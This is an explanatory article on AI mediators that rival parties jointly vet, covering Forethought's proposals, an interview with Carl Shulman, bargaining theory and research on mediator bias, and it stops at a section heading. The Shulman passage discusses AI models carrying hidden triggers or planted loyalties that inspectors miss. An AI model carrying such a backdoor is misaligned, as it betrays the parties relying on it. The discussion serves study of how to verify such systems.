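# AI mediators that rival parties vet together

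## What a jointly vetted AI mediator would be

A jointly vetted AI mediator is a computer program that parties who distrust each other use as a go-between in a negotiation or dialogue, after each party has examined and approved that same program by methods it trusts. In current proposals the program is nearly always built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The parties might be two companies in a contract dispute, factions in a divided town or hostile governments. No such system is known to have settled a serious conflict. So far there are only proposals, and experiments and prototypes that each test part of the idea.

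Jointly vetted AI mediators attract interest because the disputes that most need a go-between have long been the ones where it is often hardest to find a person or institution both sides accept. Every candidate has a nationality, an employer, a history with one side, or the ability to talk to the press. A program might avoid some of these problems, since both sides could inspect it beforehand and its operator could erase it afterwards. But somebody has to build and run it, and inspecting a modern AI system is much harder than reading a contract.

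### Mediators, arbitrators, facilitators and delegates

A mediator is a third party that helps others reach an agreement but cannot impose one. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on enforcing commercial settlements across borders, defines mediation partly by the mediator's lack of authority to impose a solution. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), the standard text for wars and political conflicts, also emphasizes consent. The parties agree to the process, sometimes for only a few topics at first, and may withdraw later.

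An arbitrator is a third party whose decision the parties have agreed to accept as binding, whereas either side can reject a mediator's proposal. This difference matters a good deal when the third party is a machine. A bad proposal from a mediator wastes time and may leak a secret, but the losing side has already promised to comply with an arbitrator's decision, even a bad one.

A facilitator does less than a mediator. It runs the conversation, makes sure everyone is heard and records what people said, but it may not be aiming for an agreement. An AI delegate negotiates for one side only, as a lawyer or an envoy would. Two parties could each send a delegate to the same mediator, as they do in some of the designs described below.

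The United Nations also asks mediators to be impartial, which means treating all sides fairly and having no material interest in the outcome. Its guidance distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, because a UN mediator is typically mandated to uphold certain universal principles and may need to tell the parties so. The distinction would also matter for an AI mediator, because its builders would have to decide which proposals, if any, it should refuse to draft.

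### Two states and a withdrawal

Suppose State A keeps troops in a border district that belongs to State B, and B wants them out. A is willing to leave but fears that B will then move artillery in, so it wants its own inspectors to visit after the withdrawal. In public, A speaks of leaving over twenty-four months, and B demands that it leave within three. In private, A's generals could manage the withdrawal in eight months, and B's government could accept twelve.

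These private figures are the two states' reservation points. A reservation point is the worst deal a party would still accept over no deal, and a party works it out from what it would do if the talks failed. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School teaches negotiators to identify the plausible alternatives to a deal, estimate the value of each, pick the best one, and use it to calculate the point at which to walk away. Here both states would prefer any timetable between eight and twelve months to no agreement, and negotiators call such a range the zone of possible agreement. If A had needed at least fourteen months, there would be no such zone on timing alone, and a mediator could find one only by bringing in another issue.

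Neither state will reveal its figure. If A admitted to eight months, B would have no reason to discuss nine, and if B admitted to twelve, A would start from there. Reservation points are private information, which one party knows and the other does not, and they tend to reveal other private information. B could infer something about A's transport and the condition of its troops from the eight-month figure. A leak of the twelve-month figure could bring down B's government. If the talks collapse, each side also keeps whatever it learned about the other. So the two may hold to twenty-four and three months and fail to reach a deal that both wanted.

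The inspections add a second issue. Say A needs at least ten visits a year and B would tolerate twenty. Splitting the difference on both issues gives ten months and fifteen visits. But if A cares mostly about the visits and B mostly about speed, both would prefer eight months and twenty visits. A negotiation's integrative potential is how much both sides can gain by trading concessions in this way. Parties who conceal their priorities will often miss these gains.

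Human mediators in this situation commonly meet each side alone. UNCITRAL (2021), the commission that drafts UN texts on trade law, describes these private meetings, or caucuses, in its notes on mediation. The mediator should tell the other side that a separate meeting is taking place, but must not pass on anything a party has asked to keep confidential. The mediator may recommend terms if the parties request them. In a caucus, State A could say "eight months" and State B could say "twelve", and a mediator who had heard both would know that a deal existed and could suggest ten without explaining why. For this to work, each state has to believe that the mediator won't disclose its number. Each also has to consider how much the other side could guess about that number from the suggestion.

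### What an AI could do for them

An AI system could take on several jobs in these talks, and the two states need not hand over all of them.

- It could summarise positions. Each delegation may bring thousands of pages of maps, old agreements and legal argument, and a language model can read them all and set out where the two sides differ in substance and where they only use different words.
- It could draft common-ground statements, texts written so that people who disagree can all endorse them. The states might need a preamble about the district's history that both governments can defend at home.
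- It could propose trades, by searching through combinations of dates, visit numbers and restricted zones for packages that both sides would prefer to the one on the table.
- It could hold secrets from both sides, as a human mediator does in caucus, and use them to judge whether a deal is possible.
- It could check compliance after the signing, by reading inspection reports and troop data too sensitive to show to the other state and reporting only whether each side had kept to the terms.

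The jobs require different amounts of trust. A delegation can check a summary against its own documents. It can also judge whether it likes a proposed trade, but not whether the system passed over a better one. Keeping secrets requires more trust, because a state may learn of a leak only from its opponent's next move, or never. Checking compliance starts to become arbitration once the treaty attaches penalties to the system's findings.

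### What the parties would have to approve

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. To train it, its developer has computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, over an enormous body of text until the function predicts the next word well. The model then learns to follow instructions through further training on worked examples and people's ratings of its answers. After that, the weights stay fixed until the developer changes them. Whoever runs the model gives it standing instructions in ordinary language, usually called a system prompt, and it composes each reply from those instructions and what the users submit. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, an inspector with a full copy of the weights still cannot tell from them what the model will do in a new case.

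The two states would therefore have to agree on more than which company's AI to use. They would need to settle on the exact model, down to the weights, and on how much its developer must disclose about the training. The instructions would probably take some bargaining too, since an order to split the difference, for example, rewards whichever side opens with the more extreme demand. The states would also have to decide what each may submit, whether the other may see it, and which outputs go to one side, to both, or to nobody. They would have to agree on who operates the computer, because the operator might read confidential material on it or secretly swap the model for another. Some designers hope to prevent this with secure hardware that shuts out even the machine's owner. A new version of a model may behave differently from the one the parties tested, so they would have to freeze the old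 version or repeat the vetting.

### Where the proposal comes from

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world handles the arrival of very capable AI, has done much to set out the idea. Its paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) urged people who worry about catastrophic risks to speed up certain helpful AI applications, including automated negotiation, instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Forethought argued that negotiators often miss the best deal because time is short, there are many parties, or they cannot exchange information openly, and that AI tools might ease all three problems. It also suggested AI arms inspectors that a state could trust not to leak what they saw, and hoped that such tools would help AI companies and nations find alternatives to racing one another.

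In April 2026, Forethought published a more detailed treatment, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar. It argues that many deals that would benefit everyone never happen, and that rivals waste large resources on conflicts that leave them jointly worse off. Better coordination tools could raise productivity, help nations avoid wars and make governments easier to oversee. They might also be nearly necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI, since competing developers will otherwise tend to go faster than is good for any of them. Forethought acknowledges that the same tools could help cartels and coup plotters. It uses the term "defense-favoured" because it prefers carefully chosen projects to a general speed-up, though it does not yet claim to know which projects are best.

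The sketches treat facilitation, negotiation and arbitration as separate technologies. A facilitation system would talk briefly and privately with 3 to 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, and suggest statements or next steps, revising them in response to objections. Forethought considers this already fairly feasible and cites the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that writes group statements, as a working version of part of it.

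For negotiation, each party would have an AI delegate that learns what that party wants, and the delegates would talk through a neutral mediator. The mediator would receive private information from each side without passing it on, then search for and propose deals that all parties would consider good. A trusted third party could run the mediator in ordinary cases. Where the stakes are higher, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that everyone can read.

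The arbitration sketch would give the AI the most authority. Parties would add a clause to their contracts sending disputes to an AI adjudicator, which would gather evidence over private channels, simulate a debate between reasonable points of view and give reasons for its ruling. In some versions it would also release or withhold money held in escrow. The losing side could pay for a review, first by a machine and then by human auditors, and could finally go to court.

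In a narrower design, both states approve the code and the instructions, then submit their true positions in encrypted form. The model works out whether the positions are compatible and returns one of two answers, either that a deal is possible on certain minimum terms or that no deal is possible. If there is no deal, the system deletes everything, and neither state learns how far apart they were. Cryptographers have long been able to compute a result from several people's secrets without exposing them, but their methods need a precisely defined calculation. A language model could work with conditions as diplomats write them, such as a promise to withdraw "if inspections prove adequate", but nobody can prove in advance how it will interpret "adequate".

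In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin asked the researcher Carl Shulman how the United States and China could both trust one model to advise them and be sure that nobody had planted a hidden loyalty in it. Shulman thought the problem fairly easy if the technology is mature and widely understood, because each country could then train its own system from textbook knowledge and consult that. He gave a similar domestic example. If left-wing and right-wing computer scientists each train a model purely to predict events accurately, then use tools for examining its inner workings to find what it represents as true, their models should give the same answers. Scientists of different religions similarly agree about the age of the dinosaurs, and a bystander who cannot follow the science can still notice the agreement.

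Shulman thinks the hard case is the early period, when one side leads. The side that is behind cannot judge the leader's model well, and the leader will not want to hand it over, because the model is a large part of its bargaining power. Even if the leader does hand it over, inspectors can miss flaws. National security agencies cannot find every flaw in a large commercial software product, and an AI model can have a hidden trigger, an input that sets off planted behavior that ordinary tests don't reveal. Wiblin suggested that both sides might examine all the training data and repeat the training to confirm that they get the same model. Shulman found this too optimistic, since people have slipped deliberate vulnerabilities into software whose source code is public, but he agreed that a fuller record gives a cheater more chances to make a mistake.

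Shulman had more hope for cross-examination. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so the weaker side's AI might question the stronger side's AI under strict rules of evidence and consistency, and get reliable help from a system it doesn't trust. He also wanted each faction to have people it trusts help build and audit the models. He was talking mainly about honest advice on factual questions, which is only part of a mediator's job. Two honest models might agree on how many troops State A has in the district and still recommend different timetables, because no fact settles how the two states should divide the gains.

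### Hopes and doubts

Supporters expect an AI mediator to have more capacity than a human team and to be more transparent. It could read everything, talk to everyone and try out far more possible deals. A state can't inspect a human mediator's mind for divided loyalties, but Shulman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI has the potential to be more transparent than humans, so that people could verify to one another that it works in a particular way.

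Forethought, which advocates the proposal, wrote in April 2026 that the technology of the time could not provide the security needed for high-stakes negotiation or make an AI adjudicator's neutrality verifiable. It recommended starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office. Another concern is that if most mediators run on the same few models, a blind spot or bias in one model will affect every dispute it handles, and joint vetting will not help if both parties overlook the flaw.

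The parties may also not want a settlement. The United Nations calls their political will the determining factor in mediation and warns that some enter talks in bad faith. A state that benefits from its rival's ignorance has little reason to accept an AI mediator that would remove that advantage, however well it works.

The last doubt is whether the parties will be honest with the mediator. Forethought accepts that, under impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes benefit from misstating its position unless the parties are prepared to give up many good deals. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, gains little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to recognise. In the example, State A could tell the mediator eleven months when the truth is eight, hoping for a slower timetable. If State B also lies, saying nine instead of twelve, a mediator that works perfectly will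 report that no deal exists.

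## What theory says a mediator can achieve when parties hide information

Either state in the border dispute could misstate its private figure and wreck a deal that both wanted. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much a mediator can reduce this problem. Their models treat the mediator as a rule that turns the parties' reports into a proposal, so the results apply equally to a diplomat and a language model.

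### Why deals that both sides want still fail

War is hard to explain because it destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that weigh the costs still fight. Suppose two states dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to the two states, as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. This range always exists if there is a true probability that each side would win, neither government enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the two can divide the prize finely.

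Fearon found two convincing reasons why states still miss this range. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If each state feels sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. They could correct the error by comparing military secrets, but each has a reason to lie. A state that could win concessions by saying "we will fight over this" would say so whether or not it was true, so its rival learns nothing from hearing it. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it struck at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without exposing the plans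 that gave it those odds.

The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when nobody hides anything. A deal fails if one side will later have the motive and the power to break it. A rising state cannot bind itself to make modest demands once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but doubted that they explain many wars, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are commitment problems too.

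A mediator that only carries messages and suggests terms can address the problem of hidden information, but it can do little about broken promises unless the parties also give it control over something.

### Being honest with a mediator

A party can tell a mediator things in confidence without its rival learning them. The revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson helped to establish, describes how far this can help. It applies to any bargaining procedure, even one with bluffs and walkouts, in which each side plays as well as it can given how the other plays. A mediator could produce the same results by asking each side privately for its true position, and neither side would gain by lying.

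Myerson and Satterthwaite give the short proof in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). The mediator hears both parties' true positions, works out what each would have done in the original bargaining, and carries out the result. Lying to the mediator would only make it bargain for the party as if the party's position were different. If that helped, the party would already have bargained that way itself.

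A confidential mediator with the right rule can reproduce the outcome of any way of haggling. Anyone looking for the best procedure can therefore examine only incentive-compatible ones, in which telling the truth is each party's best strategy. But the parties can safely be honest because the mediator's rule builds in the bluffing they would have done, so any deal that bluffing would have lost is still lost.

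### Nash's formula and its weakness

A rule for dividing gains can look fair and still reward lying. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*, and some negotiation software now uses it. For each possible deal, it multiplies the two parties' gains over having no deal, then chooses the deal with the largest product. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: it never passes over a deal that would be better for both parties, it treats parties in identical positions alike, its choice does not depend on the units in which each party measures its benefits, and removing an option it would not have picked does not change its choice.

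Suppose a mediator can choose among four packages worth (8,2), (6,5), (4,7) and (2,8), with A's value first and B's second. Getting no deal is worth 0 to each party. The mediator knows the package values but has to ask each party what it would get without a deal.

| Package (A, B) | Both honest | A claims 5 | A claims 5, B claims 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8,2) | 8 × 2 = 16 | 3 × 2 = 6 | B would refuse |
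| (6,5) | 6 × 5 = 30 | 1 × 5 = 5 | B would refuse |
| (4,7) | 4 × 7 = 28 | A would refuse | A would refuse |
| (2,8) | 2 × 8 = 16 | A would refuse | A would refuse |

With honest reports the mediator picks (6,5). If A falsely claims that it could get 5 elsewhere, two packages drop out and (8,2) wins, so A gains 2 and B loses 3. A smaller lie would not work, because (6,5) still wins if A claims less than about 4.7. B can also gain by lying, since claiming 6 while A is honest would get B 7 or 8 instead of 5. If both lie, every package drops out and the talks fail, although all four would have benefited both parties.

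Nash avoided this difficulty by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. A mediator that applies his formula to whatever the parties type in cannot rely on that assumption.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

A cleverer rule might make honesty pay and still catch every good deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite tested this on the simplest possible trade, in which a seller has one object to sell to one buyer. The object is worth c to the seller, which economists call the seller's cost, and v to the buyer. They assumed the following:

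- Each party knows its own figure and only the range and likelihood of the other's.
- The two figures are independent of each other and can fall anywhere in their ranges, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties are neutral about risk and value money in the same way whether or not they trade.

They then looked for a rule under which each side does best by being honest if the other side is honest, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money. They proved that no such rule can complete every trade in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

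The obstacle is paying both parties enough to be honest. A buyer wants to understate their value for the item, v, and a seller wants to overstate their cost, c. A mediator could remove both incentives by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Each party's report would then affect whether the trade happens, but not the price that party pays or receives. But the mediator would pay out v and take in only c, so it would have to cover the difference itself. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains the general problem in the same way: each party needs a reward for being truthful, and the gains from the trade do not cover both rewards.

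Suppose every v and every c between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The gap d = v − c then has density 1 − d for positive d, so completing every worthwhile trade would yield an average gain of ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The payment scheme above would need an average subsidy of 1/6, equal to the entire gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

Without a subsidy, the best incentive-compatible rule in this case allows a trade only when v ≥ c + 1/4. Taking the same integral from 1/4 to 1 gives an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. But the rule blocks seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, the ones with the smallest gains.

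Suppose a seller has a cost of 0.40 and a buyer has a value of 0.60. The mediator must announce that there is no deal, even though it has both figures and a price of 0.50 would benefit both parties. If it made exceptions, parties would learn that exaggeration is safe and would stop reporting honestly. A language model trained to be helpful may well suggest 0.50, so the parties would have to check that it will follow the rule even when doing so blocks a good deal.

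Sealed bids can produce gains from trade as large as any mediator could. In a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied, each side writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own play, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. Both are bluffing, and they trade exactly when v ≥ c + 1/4. Schottmüller notes in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (2023) that the same game has other equilibria, some of which produce no gains at all. A mediator can steer the parties to the good equilibrium and keep their figures secret if the deal fails.

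A mediator that works for profit achieves much less. In the same example, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that a broker who keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives would earn the most by allowing only trades with v ≥ c + 1/2. This rule halves the total gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of what remains.

Liu, Qin and colleagues, in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026), proved that the best rule captures at least half of the possible gains for any pattern of values, and that for some patterns no rule captures more than half. The worst case had been an open question for forty years, and earlier work had only placed it between 32% and 74% of the possible gains.

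These best rules depend heavily on knowing how likely each value is, and rivals may not agree on that. Simpler rules require less knowledge but guarantee less. One is to toss a coin and let the winner make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. According to *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026), this always secures at least 1/π of the possible gains, about 32%, but in some cases it secures no more than 46%. A mediator could also post a price and let each side accept or refuse. With a price of 1/2 and equally likely values, that captures 75% of the gains, and each side does best by answering honestly, whatever the other does. Rivals could vet such a rule quickly, and it needs no AI. In this example, a rule that relied on a shared estimate of each other's likely values would capture only another nine percentage points.

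### Can a more intelligent mediator escape?

A more intelligent mediator faces the same limit, because the proof covers every rule that turns the parties' reports into outcomes, including rules too complicated for a person to work out. The mediator lacks information that only the parties have, and it has to give them a reason to reveal it. An AI could still be very useful, for example by inventing packages that nobody had considered, which would increase the available gains. But it could capture all of those gains only where one of the theorem's conditions fails.

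Those conditions sometimes fail. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be 0 or 3. The rule "trade at 2 if both are willing" then completes every worthwhile trade. If the cost and value have even a small chance of falling anywhere else in their ranges, the impossibility result applies again.

Negotiators who reason imperfectly may miss a profitable lie, but incentives can still limit what a mediator achieves. Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2019) replaces ideal bargainers with people who reason as experimental subjects often do. Some respond as if the other side picks at random, and others think one step further. If all values are equally likely, the rules that keep these people honest are the same as for ideal bargainers, and so is the loss of worthwhile trades.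 With other patterns of values, the strict impossibility no longer holds in general, but incentives remain a constraint. Related research disagrees about how much they limit a mediator. In a similar setting, Terri Kneeland found rules that secure every worthwhile trade by also asking people how deeply they reason and treating them differently according to the answer. Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano required equal treatment and reached the opposite conclusion.

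This looks like a poor foundation for an AI mediator in any case, because a party with a capable AI delegate could have it search for the best lie. The scheme could then no longer rely on the parties being simple-minded.

Repeated dealings can discourage lying, because two companies that trade every month can punish a lie the next month. Fearon accepts that states' statements become more credible when they meet often enough, in similar disputes, to build reputations. But concern for reputation can also lead a government to fight a damaging war rather than make a small concession, so that others do not think it weak. Some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. Repetition can also give parties a reason to hide information, because a supplier that admits it could accept a low price this year can expect the buyer to bring up that price next year. And the threat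 of future punishment does not deter a party whose victim will not survive to carry it out, a situation Fearon compares to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

Few serious negotiations concern one object. Figueroa, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026), points to patent portfolios, labour contracts and international agreements, which all bundle several matters together. Bundling can help a good deal. If two firms were trading fifty unrelated items, a mediator could limit how often each firm may claim a high cost, since neither is likely to have high costs on all fifty. Divisible goods can also help. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* reports Preston McAfee's result that the theorem can fail when the parties choose a quantity instead of trading one whole object.

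Extra issues also give the parties more to lie about. In the border dispute, State A cares most about inspection visits, but it could pretend to care most about time, then "give way" on time in exchange for visits that B would have granted anyway. Fearon cites work by James Morrow that uses this kind of private information to explain why states often fail to link issues.

Outside verification changes the problem most, because a mediator that can check a claim does not have to pay the parties to be honest. Even partial evidence may be enough. Schottmüller notes that if the two parties' private figures tend to move together, a mediator can in theory learn both at no cost. It compares the two reports, rewards those that fit and fines those that do not. Satellite images or bank records could serve a similar purpose, as long as the parties can afford the fines and would pay them.

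Some secrets are easier to check than others. Inspectors could count State A's trucks and conclude that it can withdraw in eight months, but they have no comparable way to measure how long a delay B's government could survive.

Schottmüller also examined what happens when the parties know less about their own interests. Suppose the buyer learns only whether v is above 1/3 and the seller only whether c is below 2/3. If they trade at 1/2 whenever both conditions hold, they capture 89% of the possible gains, more than the 84% available to fully informed parties. With finer but still incomplete information, they capture about 97.5%. Piero Gottardi and Claudio Mezzetti designed a form of shuttle diplomacy in which the mediator informs each side a little at a time, and the parties capture all the possible gains. An AI that analysed the dispute for both sides might achieve the same result, but only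 if the parties began uninformed and agreed to stay that way. Two states with their own analysts are unlikely to meet either condition.

### When a mediator does as well as an arbitrator

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, each party can refuse to take part, but only before it hears the terms. A sovereign state can also reject the terms afterwards and go to war. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani found in *Mediation and Peace* (2015) that, in their model, a third party with no power to enforce its decision can achieve as much as one with that power.

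Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and war would destroy 20 of it. Each state has a 40% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only it knows which. Evenly matched states each expect 40 from war, while a strong state expects 60 against a weak one, which expects 20. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects 52 from war, so it will refuse an even split, which would give it 50.

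The best arbitrator for this case privately asks each state whether it is strong or weak. If both say weak, it splits the prize evenly. If one says strong and the other weak, it awards the strong state 57.5. If both say strong, it imposes an even split three times in eight, and otherwise it walks away and they fight. The chance that it walks away deters weak states from claiming to be strong, since a weak state that lies risks fighting a strong one. The overall chance of peace is 90%.

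A mediator cannot copy this directly. From an award of 57.5, the strong state would learn that its rival is weak, and it would then fight for 60. So when a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator randomizes, proposing 60–40 three times in four and an even split one time in four. A strong state offered an even split cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. With these numbers the two are equally likely, so war is worth exactly 50 and the state has no reason to refuse. On average the strong state still gets 57.5 against a weak rival, and the chance of peace is again 90%.

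The mediator lowers the risk of war by keeping what each state tells it confidential. If the two states talked directly, a weak one would have to reveal its weakness to its opponent, so it would be more tempted to lie, and preventing that would take a harsher deterrent. In the best version of direct talks in which both states are honest, five out of six pairs of strong states fight, compared with five out of eight under the mediator. The overall risk of war is 13.3% with direct talks and 10% with the mediator.

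This result requires a mediator that can commit to quitting. Hörner and colleagues found that without this power a mediator may do no better than direct talks, and an arbitrator could not get the parties to take part. A fixed program might have an advantage here over a diplomat, who will always be tempted to try again. But the parties must not be able to restart the program, or run it repeatedly until they can infer each other's secrets. Both governments would also have to knowingly approve, in advance, a program that will sometimes quit and leave them to go to war even when its information shows that both would be better off with an even split.

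The model makes other assumptions that may not hold in a real dispute. The mediator is impartial, has no money or information of its own, and wants only to make war less likely. The parties also believe that it follows its rule, and human mediators often struggle to earn that trust. The comparison with direct talks covers only simple exchanges, although mediation still helped when the researchers tried somewhat richer ones.

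Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the states are hiding. In this model they hide their strength, which affects what a war would bring to both of them. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay studied states that hide only how much a war would hurt their own side, and found no advantage in shuttle diplomacy over direct talks. The private figures in the border dispute are closer to Fey and Ramsay's case, because each concerns what one state could manage or tolerate. A confidential mediator could still keep those figures from leaking, but there is less theoretical reason to expect it to produce more agreements.

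### Giving the mediator the right to act

None of these methods solves the commitment problem, in which both sides know everything and still cannot trust each other to keep a promise. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied a mediator that can help. Each party may let the mediator act for it, and everyone knows beforehand how the mediator will act. The mediator has no power over a party that declines. If delegating is each party's best choice when the others also delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium.

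Suppose two states must each decide whether to withdraw their troops. If both withdraw, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither does, each gets 1. Without a mediator, both will stay, because staying is better for each state whatever the other does. Now suppose a mediator announces this rule: "If both of you give me the decision, I will withdraw both armies. If only one of you does, I will keep that army where it is." A state that refuses can get at most 1, and a state that joins can get 3, so both join without the mediator threatening or forcing either of them.

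Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mainly on a stricter version, called strong mediated equilibrium, where no group of parties can do better by leaving together. They showed that mediators can achieve this in a wide range of situations. This matters for talks among many parties, where a few might make a side deal. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found in *Routing Mediators* that what such a mediator can achieve also depends on what it can observe. In the troop example, the mediator only has to know who has joined.

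The method assumes that the mediator is completely reliable and that the mediator, not the party, controls the action. A party that can reverse its decision at the last moment has not committed to anything. The method suits money well, because a bank or a program can hold both sides' deposits and release them together, but it does not suit armies, because a general who has given a machine the right to withdraw troops can still order them to stay.

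## Whether human mediators need to be neutral to be believed

The bargaining models described so far mostly assume that the parties believe the mediator. Human mediators have to earn that belief, and political scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether neutrality helps. Oran Young made impartiality part of the definition of a mediator in 1967. Saadia Touval replied in 1975 that mediators can gain acceptance and succeed without it.

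### Two warnings about a coming attack

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade its generals to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight if they didn't. By Haig's account, Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The mediation failed, and Britain went to war as Haig had warned. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, Russian officials told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms after talks with the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin.

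*Which Side Are You On?*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003), attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig admitted to siding with the British, so Galtieri could expect him to give that warning whether or not it was true. Russia sided with Serbia, so it had no reason to frighten Serbia into a needless concession. At least one scholar disputes this reading of 1999, arguing that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then and that the invasion threat mattered little.

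Kydd's more surprising claim is that a mediator with no favourite has the same problem as Haig. His model has a holder, which controls most of a disputed territory, and a challenger, which may or may not be willing to fight for more. It runs as follows:

1. The challenger learns what a war would cost it. The holder does not know this figure.
2. The mediator gets a hint, from its own intelligence or contacts, about whether the challenger is resolute, meaning that it would rather fight than accept the present division.
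3. The mediator tells the holder either "resolute" or "not resolute".
4. The holder makes an offer, and the challenger accepts it or fights.

In Kydd's numerical example, the holder has 60% of the territory but only a 40% chance of winning a war for all of it, and war would harm it as much as losing 30% of the territory. The harm to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40%, so the challenger is resolute half the time. The mediator's hint is right 60% of the time.

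Without a mediator, the holder does best by offering the challenger 55%, and the risk of war is 12.5%. If it believes a warning that the challenger is resolute, it raises the offer to about 58%. If it believes a reassurance, it offers only 50%. The risk of war, as the mediator sees it, is then:

| The mediator's hint | It says "resolute" | It says "not resolute" |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger is resolute | 5% | 30% |
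| Challenger is not resolute | 3% | 20% |

Saying "resolute" makes war less likely whatever the hint, so a mediator who cares only about peace will always say it. Because the holder can work this out, it learns nothing from the warning and offers 55% as before.

A mediator that leans towards the holder doesn't want it to give away territory unnecessarily. It will say so when it thinks the challenger would back down, so the holder can believe it when it warns that the challenger would fight. This only works if the lean is strong. If the mediator would also lose 30% from a war, it must care about the holder's share at least 78% as much as the holder does. Above 138%, it loses credibility again because it would advise against concessions even when the holder would want to make them.

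Kydd concludes that mediation reduces conflict, but this doesn't always follow from his own numbers. In this example, an honest mediator warns and reassures equally often, so the average risk of war is halfway between 5% and 20%, or 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. The holder still gains, because it makes its larger offers when they are more likely to be needed. With other values, honest reports can lower the overall risk if the holder would otherwise have conceded nothing, or raise it if the holder would otherwise have conceded enough to satisfy every possible challenger.

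Suitable mediators are also scarce. Haig's long association with British officials let him judge British intentions but made him useless to Argentina.

### Vouching for both sides

Two years later, in *The Honest Broker* (2005), a working paper that led to a 2006 article, Kydd came to a different conclusion about bias. In his model, two sides are considering a peace deal, and each fears that the other will cheat. Each gets 1 if both keep the deal and 0 if neither does. A side that cheats alone gets an amount only it knows, and its victim loses something. Even a side that would prefer peace may break the deal out of fear. For example, a side that would get 0.8 by cheating alone and lose 0.2 by being cheated will keep the deal only if it thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to keep it too.

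The mediator knows something about how each side has behaved before, and privately tells each whether the other is trustworthy. A mediator who only wants a deal will vouch for everyone. A mediator who favours one side will always vouch for that side, since the result is either peace or an advantage for its favourite. It could give its favourite an honest opinion of the other side, but the other side would have no reason to believe what it says about the favourite. Both sides can believe a mediator only if it would rather see no deal than see either of them cheated. Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse".

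In the first model, the mediator either ranks the possible settlements as one party does or does not care which one the parties choose. The second model adds a mediator who prefers a compromise to victory by either side, and who therefore shares each side's wish not to be exploited. The mediator has to convince one listener in the first model and two in the second. In both models, a mediator who cares only about peace fails to convince anyone.

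Some of the wider disagreement comes from different uses of the word "neutral". Robert Rauchhaus found that neutral mediators can be credible, but he meant mediators whose preferred settlement lies between the two on offer. In his 2003 paper, Kydd used the word for mediators with no preference.

Concern for its reputation can keep a mediator honest when its other motives would not. Kydd also considered a mediator that the parties keep hiring until it vouches for someone who then cheats. If it values future work enough, it has reason to be honest even if it is moderately biased or has no interest in the terms. Merchants at medieval fairs relied on private judges in this way, asking them whether a trading partner had honoured past contracts. The incentive is weaker in rare, high-stakes talks. When President Clinton brought the Israeli and Palestinian leaders to Camp David in 2000, success would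 have brought an enormous reward, and a comparable opportunity might never have come again.

### When the mediator knows only what the parties say

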